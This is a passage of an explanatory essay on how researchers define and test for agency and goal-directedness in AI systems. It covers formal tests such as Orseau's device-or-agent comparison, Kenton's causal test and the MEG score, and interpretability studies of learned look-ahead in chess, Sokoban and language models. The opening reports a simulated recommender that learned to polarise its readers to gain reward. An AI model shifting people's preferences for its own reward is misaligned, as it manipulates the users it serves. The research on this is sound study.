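The experiment is weak evidence about real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on research into social media but describe their version as greatly simplified. Polarising the readers also brought little benefit. A crude program that recommended at random for the first third of the run, then stuck to the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise its readers every time the researchers retrained it.

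Companies now train rankings on what people do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, a site where people find and save images. In a live test, its search ranking took account of what users did later in their visit as well as their immediate response. The share of searches that led to a significant action, such as a click or a save, rose by 0.25%.

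On the home page, Pinterest's engineers went further and rewarded the ranking for changing what people looked at. They doubled the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with something unlike their established interests. The proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. These effects are tiny, and Wang and colleagues measured activity rather than opinions. Unlike a search engine that only matches words, this ranking pushes its users towards a state that somebody chose, though they may well be glad of a new interest.

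Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the gardening example, the model would keep the figure for politics at 30%, so the recommender would gain nothing by changing the reader's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a reader who became interested in politics independently would still get gardening articles. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that whether the proposal works depends on how the designers obtained the model of the user.

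Removing the incentive doesn't stop people's preferences from changing, either. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tried a related method on simulated users and found that their preferences still drifted, though less than before. In that simulation, tastes shift faster when users see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them topics they like.

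## Can agency be tested for?

The simulated recommender's program contained nothing about opinions, so the experimenters had to watch it run to find out that it polarised its readers. Several researchers have tried to turn this kind of observation into a general test for agency. Most build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that people are right to credit a system with goals if doing so helps them predict what it will do.

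### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to what the system is made of. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what its makers built it to do. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

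In principle, an observer could predict a chess engine's next move from its circuits, from its source code, or from the beliefs and goals attributed to it. In practice, nobody could do it from the voltages in the circuits, and working through the code by hand would take far too long. But anyone who assumes that the engine knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will recapture a queen, even if nothing inside the machine resembles a human wish.

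*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a curve, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works at all. Orseau and colleagues point out that "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the target temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, so neither has a clear advantage. A program that plays Go well is much easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism.

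*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that Dennett's intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI systems. When a system books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The paper also treats an exact definition of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem. Dennett's idea doesn't supply one because it doesn't specify how much better a prediction has to be, or what it should be compared with.

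### Device or agent?

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison exact. They call a system a "device" if one describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if one describes it by a goal and assumes that it mostly chooses the best action for reaching that goal. Any behaviour fits both descriptions to some degree. If the agent description gives the observed actions a probability of A, the device description gives them a probability of D, and both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

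P(agent) = A / (A + D)

An experiment applied this test to a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description has four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device description has a rule for each context, which consists of the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 contexts and about 10^14 possible sets of rules. Both descriptions allow for mistakes, and the formulas average over every possible rate of mistakes.

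Suppose the triangle takes T steps and there is always exactly one best move for a given goal. If k of its steps are best for that goal, the probability of its actions is:

(1/3)^(T − k) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The agent description's overall probability is the average of this over the four goals. For the device description, each context contributes

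3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (n + 3)!

where n is the number of times the triangle was in that context, and a, b, c and d are the number of times it then made each of the four moves. Multiplying the contributions of all the contexts gives D.

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a straight corridor towards the magenta balloon, with an empty square ahead each time and the other balloons behind it. The agent formula gives the first step an even chance of being the best one, and raises the chance after each success. The probability of ten best steps in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. Only one of the four goals fits these moves, so the average over the goals is about 1/44. The device formula first gives each of the four moves an equal chance, then raises the chance of a move each time it is made in the same context. Ten moves to the right in the same context have a probability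 of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286.

In a zigzag corridor, the triangle alternates between moving right and moving up. The device description now needs two rules, one for each context, and each rule covers five steps. It gives each set of five steps a probability of 1/56, so the probability of all ten is 1/3,136. The agent description is no worse than before, since the goal hasn't changed.

Now suppose all four balloons are in a side passage halfway along the corridor, and the triangle goes straight past it. Its first five steps are the best ones whichever balloon is its goal, but its last five take it away from all four.

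| Ten steps | Agent description, A | Device description, D | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor, towards a balloon | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| Zigzag corridor, towards a balloon | 1/44 | 1/3,136 | 0.99 |
| Straight corridor, past all the balloons | 1/673,596 | 1/286 | 0.0004 |
| Zigzag corridor, past all the balloons | 1/673,596 | 1/3,136 | 0.005 |

Orseau and colleagues tested longer paths. They reported the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

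| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

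A system can be quite bad at reaching its goal and still count as an agent, as the one on the roundabout route did when it took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The system that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent description that allows for such switches. Without it, the figure for the agent description was 92.1, and the device description did better.

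The result for random movement is misleading. Giving every move a one-in-four chance would score about 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than either description. The triangle is classified as a device because the calculation has no category for behaviour that neither description explains.

The probability also depends heavily on which goals the observer has listed. If the straight corridor were part of a world with 100 possible goals, only one of which fitted, A would be about 1/1,100 and P(agent) would fall from 0.87 to 0.21. The list of devices matters too. If it included every possible program, some would be planners, and any agent could be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. The agent description could then be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues consider giving less weight to programs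 that take a long time to run. They accept that the answer is relative to an observer and describe it as a subjective probability.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A clockwork toy that can only roll to the right would take the same ten steps along the straight corridor. It would also get a P(agent) of 0.87, even though it would keep rolling right if somebody moved the balloon.

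In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind illustrate this kind of objection with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as much as possible, but only by accident, and a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake it for an agent. They also object that the method of Orseau and colleagues cannot work for very simple choices, because there is too little behaviour to describe. The grid-world formulas support this second objection, since after a single step that is best for only one of the four goals, A and D are both 1/4 and P(agent) is exactly one half.

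Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

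- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right when the cheese is usually there. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, it should go left. It should also go left if they instead make the floor so slippery that it slides the wrong way three times in four. If they make both changes, it should go right again. A mouse that responds in this way is choosing its direction based on the outcome, whereas a mouse that always goes right is not.

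The test is fair only if the mouse knows about the changes. The experimenters could repeat the trial many times after each change, so that the mouse can learn about it, and then see what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled.

A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a set are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always make the best possible decision whatever the experimenters change.

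The test can give wrong results if its assumptions fail. When a person and a robot share the same goal, it treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own goal only by changing another agent's behaviour.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose somebody replaces the heater in a room with a cooler. When the temperature falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the cooler on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. Changing its stored target temperature is different, because the thermostat's signal still has the same effect.

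They add that the answer changes if one includes the process that created the thermostat. If its designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have wired it the other way round. The thermostat and its designers together are therefore an agent by this definition.

Kenton and colleagues treat policies learned by reinforcement learning in the same way. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the new conditions would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy. They stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

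Treating a thermostat and its maker as one system is a useful way to explain why thermostats seem purposeful, but almost any manufactured object would also pass the test if it were combined with its maker. For example, the maker of a bottle cap would make it wider if the bottle had a wider neck. The cap and its maker would pass together because of how people make things, so we would learn very little about the cap from the result.

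### Editing the rules of chess

Stockfish could immediately search for moves under new rules of chess, but a table of its existing moves could not adapt to them. The causal test implies a similar difference between an engine that searches and a trained network that doesn't, even if they play equally well. This difference is inferred from the definition, and Kenton and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

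If chess had a rule that any piece making a capture also leaves the board, taking a pawn with a queen would lose the queen. A programmer could give an engine this rule by changing the code that works out the position after each move. On its next turn, the engine would look ahead, find that the capture leaves it without a queen, and reject the move.

A trained network that plays without searching would not adapt to the new rules without retraining. Its input, the arrangement of pieces, would be the same as before, so it would give the capture the same probability. AlphaZero would partly adapt, because its search would use the new rules while its network still favoured moves that were good under the old ones.

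Orseau and colleagues would classify the network differently. One of their examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in Go and can play well without any search. They think it strongly invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the current position. Describing it mechanically means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state. Their test measures how well a goal explains the moves the network makes, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do if those moves had different effects.

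Even the engine that searches adapts only when somebody updates its copy of the rules. If the programmer had changed only the official rules, the engine would have gone on making bad captures. One could also treat the rules as part of the engine's input, together with the position. Its policy is then a single fixed function from rules and positions to moves, and this function hasn't changed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The method of Kenton and colleagues requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning that they determine how other variables depend on each other. But there is no rule for deciding what counts as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues draw the mouse example in two essentially equivalent ways, one with mechanism variables and one without, and the algorithm finds an agent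 only in the first.

### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of the people behind the causal test, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, their measure is:

MEG = highest average of [log p(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

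MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", and the logarithms are natural ones. The probability p comes from a model of a decision-maker that favours actions with higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible:

p(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β determines how reliably the model chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it chooses the best action almost every time. The test uses the value of β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, so a system that often chooses badly can still show some goal-directedness. For a sequence of decisions, the test adds up the contributions from each decision, and the expected utilities must account for later decisions.

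Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts this with the same probability, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

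A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. This makes sense for testing whether the mouse's success or failure is an accident, but it has odd results. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" would get the full 0.69 per reading. If the heater were replaced with a cooling machine, the thermostat would always choose wrongly, yet it would still score 0.69 when measured against the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

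The maximum score depends on the number of options. An engine that always chose the single best of 32 legal moves would score log 32, or about 3.5 per move, and so would a table that listed the same moves. That is five times the thermostat's score, but only because the engine has more wrong options to avoid.

The measure has some desirable properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome, provided that every possible goal concerning each outcome is allowed. For example, if the result of a chess game depends only on the final position, a program must be at least as strongly directed at the position as at the result. The converse doesn't hold, so a high score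 for the position is no evidence that an engine is pursuing prize money.

They tested the measure on a simulated traveller that crosses a grid beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The traveller gets 10 points in the goal square, and loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else. When it acted at random a tenth of the time and otherwise made the best move, it scored 2.4 on the measure for this goal. That score fell to 0.2 when it acted at random half the time, and to below 0.01 when it did so nine-tenths of the time.

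In a second experiment, the traveller always acted optimally, but the goal became easier to reach. The traveller scored 37.8 with a goal region one square long, 21.4 with two squares, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many other policies would also have succeeded. MacDermott and colleagues also used a neural network to find the goal that best fitted the traveller's behaviour. The score then stayed between 32 and 36, because the traveller always headed for the nearest part of the region, and this narrower goal predicted its route better than the assigned goal did.

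The main weakness is that someone has to choose which outcomes to consider. Any system whose actions follow fixed rules trivially gets the maximum score for a suitable goal that concerns only those actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore be uninformative. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if the chosen outcomes leave out the one it is pursuing.

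The result can also change with the circumstances. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get completely different scores. Kenton and colleagues' approach has an advantage here, since testing a system under changed conditions can distinguish a goal it pursues from one that merely fits its past behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but leave this to future work.

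### Wanting cheese, or any cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that reliably heads for a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry. One can always add conditions to a goal, and behaviour that fits the simple version may fit the longer one equally well. A chess engine's goal could be to win, to win within 40 moves, or to win on a board of exactly 64 squares.

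More experiments would settle some of these cases. Replacing the cheese with bread would show whether the mouse wants cheese or just food. But nobody can test every possible condition, so some uncertainty about the goal will always remain. That uncertainty is a good reason not to claim that a test has found a system's one true goal, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the mouse is pursuing something and a stone isn't.

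Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good for finding it, and the MEG score is zero. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. But a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is correct in this case.

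They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, the method they were criticising examines a network's activity while it runs, not its stored weights, so this result is only indirect evidence against it.

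The strongest objection to the causal test and the MEG score concerns systems that respond to each other. The diagrams behind both are simplest when there is a single decision-maker. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, and so on. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Chess engines avoid most of this because minimax assumes the opponent will make the best reply.

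### Tests since 2025

Recent work has extended these tests to groups and to language models. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when several agents together count as a single agent. It keeps the central idea of the causal test, that a system's goal can be identified from how it would have acted differently in other circumstances.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines observation of behaviour with a search for goal-related information inside the model. The paper points out that experiments can identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly, including in every new environment. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

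Everitt and colleagues have tried to separate willingness from ability. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, they first measure what a language model can do in simple tasks, then work out the best result it could achieve with those abilities and compare this with its actual result. A system that fails at a task it could have done counts as less goal-directed than one that fails because the task is beyond it. The MEG calculation doesn't make this distinction, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell and one with little interest in cheese could both score 0.19.

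*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a different sort of test, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari based on legal ideas of intention. It draws on American case law to grade systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. For purpose, a system at level 0 has no representation of a goal and only reacts, while a system at level 4 directs itself across different contexts. A thermostat only reacts, but it stores a target, so it doesn't fit level 0 neatly.

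In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes measuring how far a system is from an "ideal" agent that balances curiosity with control over its surroundings. Kapelko concedes that this definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds", and has not tested it on any system.

### Is the answer arbitrary?

The tests give conflicting results for both the thermostat and the trained network, and each test's result can change with the list of goals, variables or outcomes used. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition, under which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires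 an observer to make a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a "reference frame".

For a thermostat, the choices might be:

| Condition | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box and the heater |
| Source of action | Include the designers' decisions among the possible causes | Leave the designers out |
| Goal | Count any goal that fits the behaviour | Count only goals that make it easier to predict |
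| Adjustment | Count any change in the signal | Count only a change in the rule that produces the signal |

The thermostat adapts every time it turns the heater on under the first choice of what counts as adjustment, but never under the second. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal fits the goal of sending that signal. An observer therefore needs a principle for ruling out trivial goals.

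Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this. In their method, whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different goals. The actor tries to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to make accurate predictions. In a coarser model, which is also accurate, the whole system is a single agent that seeks reward.

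The answer can depend on the choice of frame without that choice being arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues repeatedly call it so. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track and still relative to the seat, but the passenger's speed relative to either is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, anyone can check whether a thermostat will reverse its signal when the heater starts to cool the room.

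The comparison with physics is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has comparable rules for agency. Abel and colleagues admit that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, although they suggest that Dennett's stance could become such a principle if people preferred the frame that predicts or explains the most.

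That principle would rule out a great deal. A rock may fit the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, as Abel and colleagues put it, but believing this doesn't help anyone predict anything new about the rock. Kenton and colleagues narrow the choice further by advising that a model's variables should represent things people care about, and that it should be clear how to measure and change each one.

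Prediction still depends on who is predicting, which was also the difficulty with Yudkowsky's account of optimisation. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the model somebody uses to observe it. That seems right, but such a relation can still be objective. Anyone given the list of goals and the formulas will calculate a P(agent) of 0.87 for the triangle in the straight corridor.

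Some verdicts also hold under any reasonable frame. None makes a rock more of an agent than a mouse. The choice of frame matters most for systems such as the thermostat and the frozen network, which behave as if they had a goal under familiar conditions but don't adapt when their actions start to have different effects. For these systems, which frame to use depends on what someone needs to know. A tenant who wants to predict when the heating will come on can safely assume that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but that assumption isn't safe for an engineer who is about to replace the heater with an air conditioner.

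## Do trained networks search internally, and does that make them agents?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well, so nobody can identify one from behaviour alone. A programmer can check whether Stockfish searches by reading its code. A trained network's program is a list of millions of numbers that nobody wrote, and those numbers could encode a search procedure or a huge collection of rules of thumb. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside several game-playing networks to find out which they contain.

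### Working out an answer or learning it

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser computes the best answer to each problem from scratch. An amortised optimiser learns from a large set of problems and good answers how to go straight from a new problem to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many uses, each of which takes little.

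The bakery's solver is a direct optimiser. Suppose that the bakery's flour and oven slots vary from day to day, and that the best mix has always used up both. With F units of flour and V slots, a program trained on the solver's past answers could learn that:

- loaves = (3F − V)/5
- cakes = (2V − F)/5

For 100 units and 150 slots, the learned rule gives 30 loaves and 40 cakes without any search. If the bakery then buys an oven with 320 slots, the solver returns 100 cakes and no loaves, while the learned rule returns 108 cakes and minus 4 loaves.

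The learned rule fails because the new problem is unlike any in its training. The solver's answer is correct for the problem as stated, but none of its earlier answers had the bakery stop making bread. If the objective function leaves out customers who come in for a loaf and also buy a cake, stopping could be a costly mistake. Millidge expects the same pattern in advanced AI. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave very differently from before, so its safety depends on its objective. An amortised optimiser's behaviour tends to stay close to its training examples, and the main danger is that it will generalise badly.

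He thinks amortised systems are probably safer. One reader objected that a program that generates its own training examples by exploring could find the same unwanted solutions as a direct optimiser and learn them.

Many systems combine a trained network with explicit search, as AlphaZero does with its tree search. A network might also contain a direct optimiser, which searches for a solution to each new problem, if the best way to imitate a searcher is to search. Millidge doubted that current networks could do much internal search, because they compute each output in a fixed number of steps and cannot easily branch or loop. Some commenters thought he was too confident, since nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs.

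### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well an amortised system could play chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, a simple program gets the network's estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

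The network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, finding every move of the solution in each. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

| Player | Search program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
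| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The comparison is rough because the players had different training and inputs, but search clearly still helps. Adding it raised AlphaZero's rating by about 700 points and Leela's by more than 550.

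The network also had trouble finishing games. It sorts its estimates into 128 bands, and a position with mate in three can fall into the same top band as one with mate in five, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. In games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from a search program. Against other programs on the site, the network's rating was 2299.

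*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a newer network built by the Leela project. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design outperform theirs at a similar size and need less computation. In one example, the Leela network correctly evaluates a fortress as a draw and finds the only move that holds it. Fortresses are the positions in which Stockfish's deep search was least useful.

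These results show that a network can play very well without an external search program, but they don't rule out search inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, the successive stages of a network's computation. Networks with two layers solved 55% of a set of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81%, though those with four did worse than those with two. Extra layers could provide more steps for an internal search, but they could equally allow more elaborate rules of thumb.

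### Looking ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's policy network considers future moves. They studied the network without its usual tree search. Each of its 15 layers holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect its decision.

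The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network computes this sequence in advance, its computations about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

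To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both versions, replaced the numbers for one square at one layer of the original run with those from the altered run, and let the network finish. If the correct move became much less likely, the original numbers for that square had held information the network needed.

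They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

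They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters. The probe alone would show only that the information is present, but the other two experiments show that the network uses it.

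Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which the network was likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. They also followed a single line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behaviour varies greatly with the position. This evidence makes the network look more like a searcher, but it doesn't show that the network picks a line by comparing scores.

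### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes computes the right move but then outputs a different one. They calculated which move it would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as before.

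The later layers seem to favour safe play. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of those where the network dropped the right move involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity near the end of its computation so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network found the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. Its success rate on the general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

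The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A*, by contrast, has no later stage that swaps the shortest route it has found for one that resembles the routes drivers usually take. In Leela's network, look-ahead is only one influence on the choice of move, so the network fits the structural definition of an optimiser only loosely.

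### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in world model or planning procedure. They said the network would count as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

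The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activity whether it would push a box off each square and, if so, in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the results formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When they made the network wait for five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate.

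To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short one. They then added numbers to its activity to mark the short path as unused and steer the network towards the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the player took the long path 98.8% of the time and the box 80.6%. Random changes of about the same size succeeded 27.8% of the time for the player and 4.1% for the box. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network appears to abandon a blocked or inefficient route.

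*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network contains grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the board. In some of these grids, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these grids had stored from the previous step, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other grids reduced it by 10.5%.

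Connections between the grids extend each route one square at a time, so they encode part of how a push changes the board. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. The researchers used this knowledge to get the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the connections between the grids 1.4 times as strong.

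This network extends several candidate routes, drops those that fail, and keeps the strongest, which is close to direct optimisation. It also repeats its computations, which fits Millidge's view that search needs some kind of loop. Leela's policy network is a better test of his doubts because it does not loop. The evidence suggests that a fixed number of steps is enough for some look-ahead, though perhaps not for a thorough search.

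### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They argue that being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity is not enough, since a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is completely predictable but has no plan.

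One of their tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed, and the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the representation of words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it corrected many mistakes.

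Longer plans were rare. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but didn't write the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", that model picked "rabbit" and then wrote a line about hunger that led up to the word.

Other recent work also finds short planning horizons. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's next eight tokens from its internal activity. For the first two, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time, but accuracy was lower for later tokens except in tasks with a regular pattern. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar steep decline in Llama and Qwen models. Both papers rely on reading future tokens from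 internal activity, which *Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats as weaker evidence than experiments that change that activity. Planning also increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so these results may underestimate what the largest current models can do.

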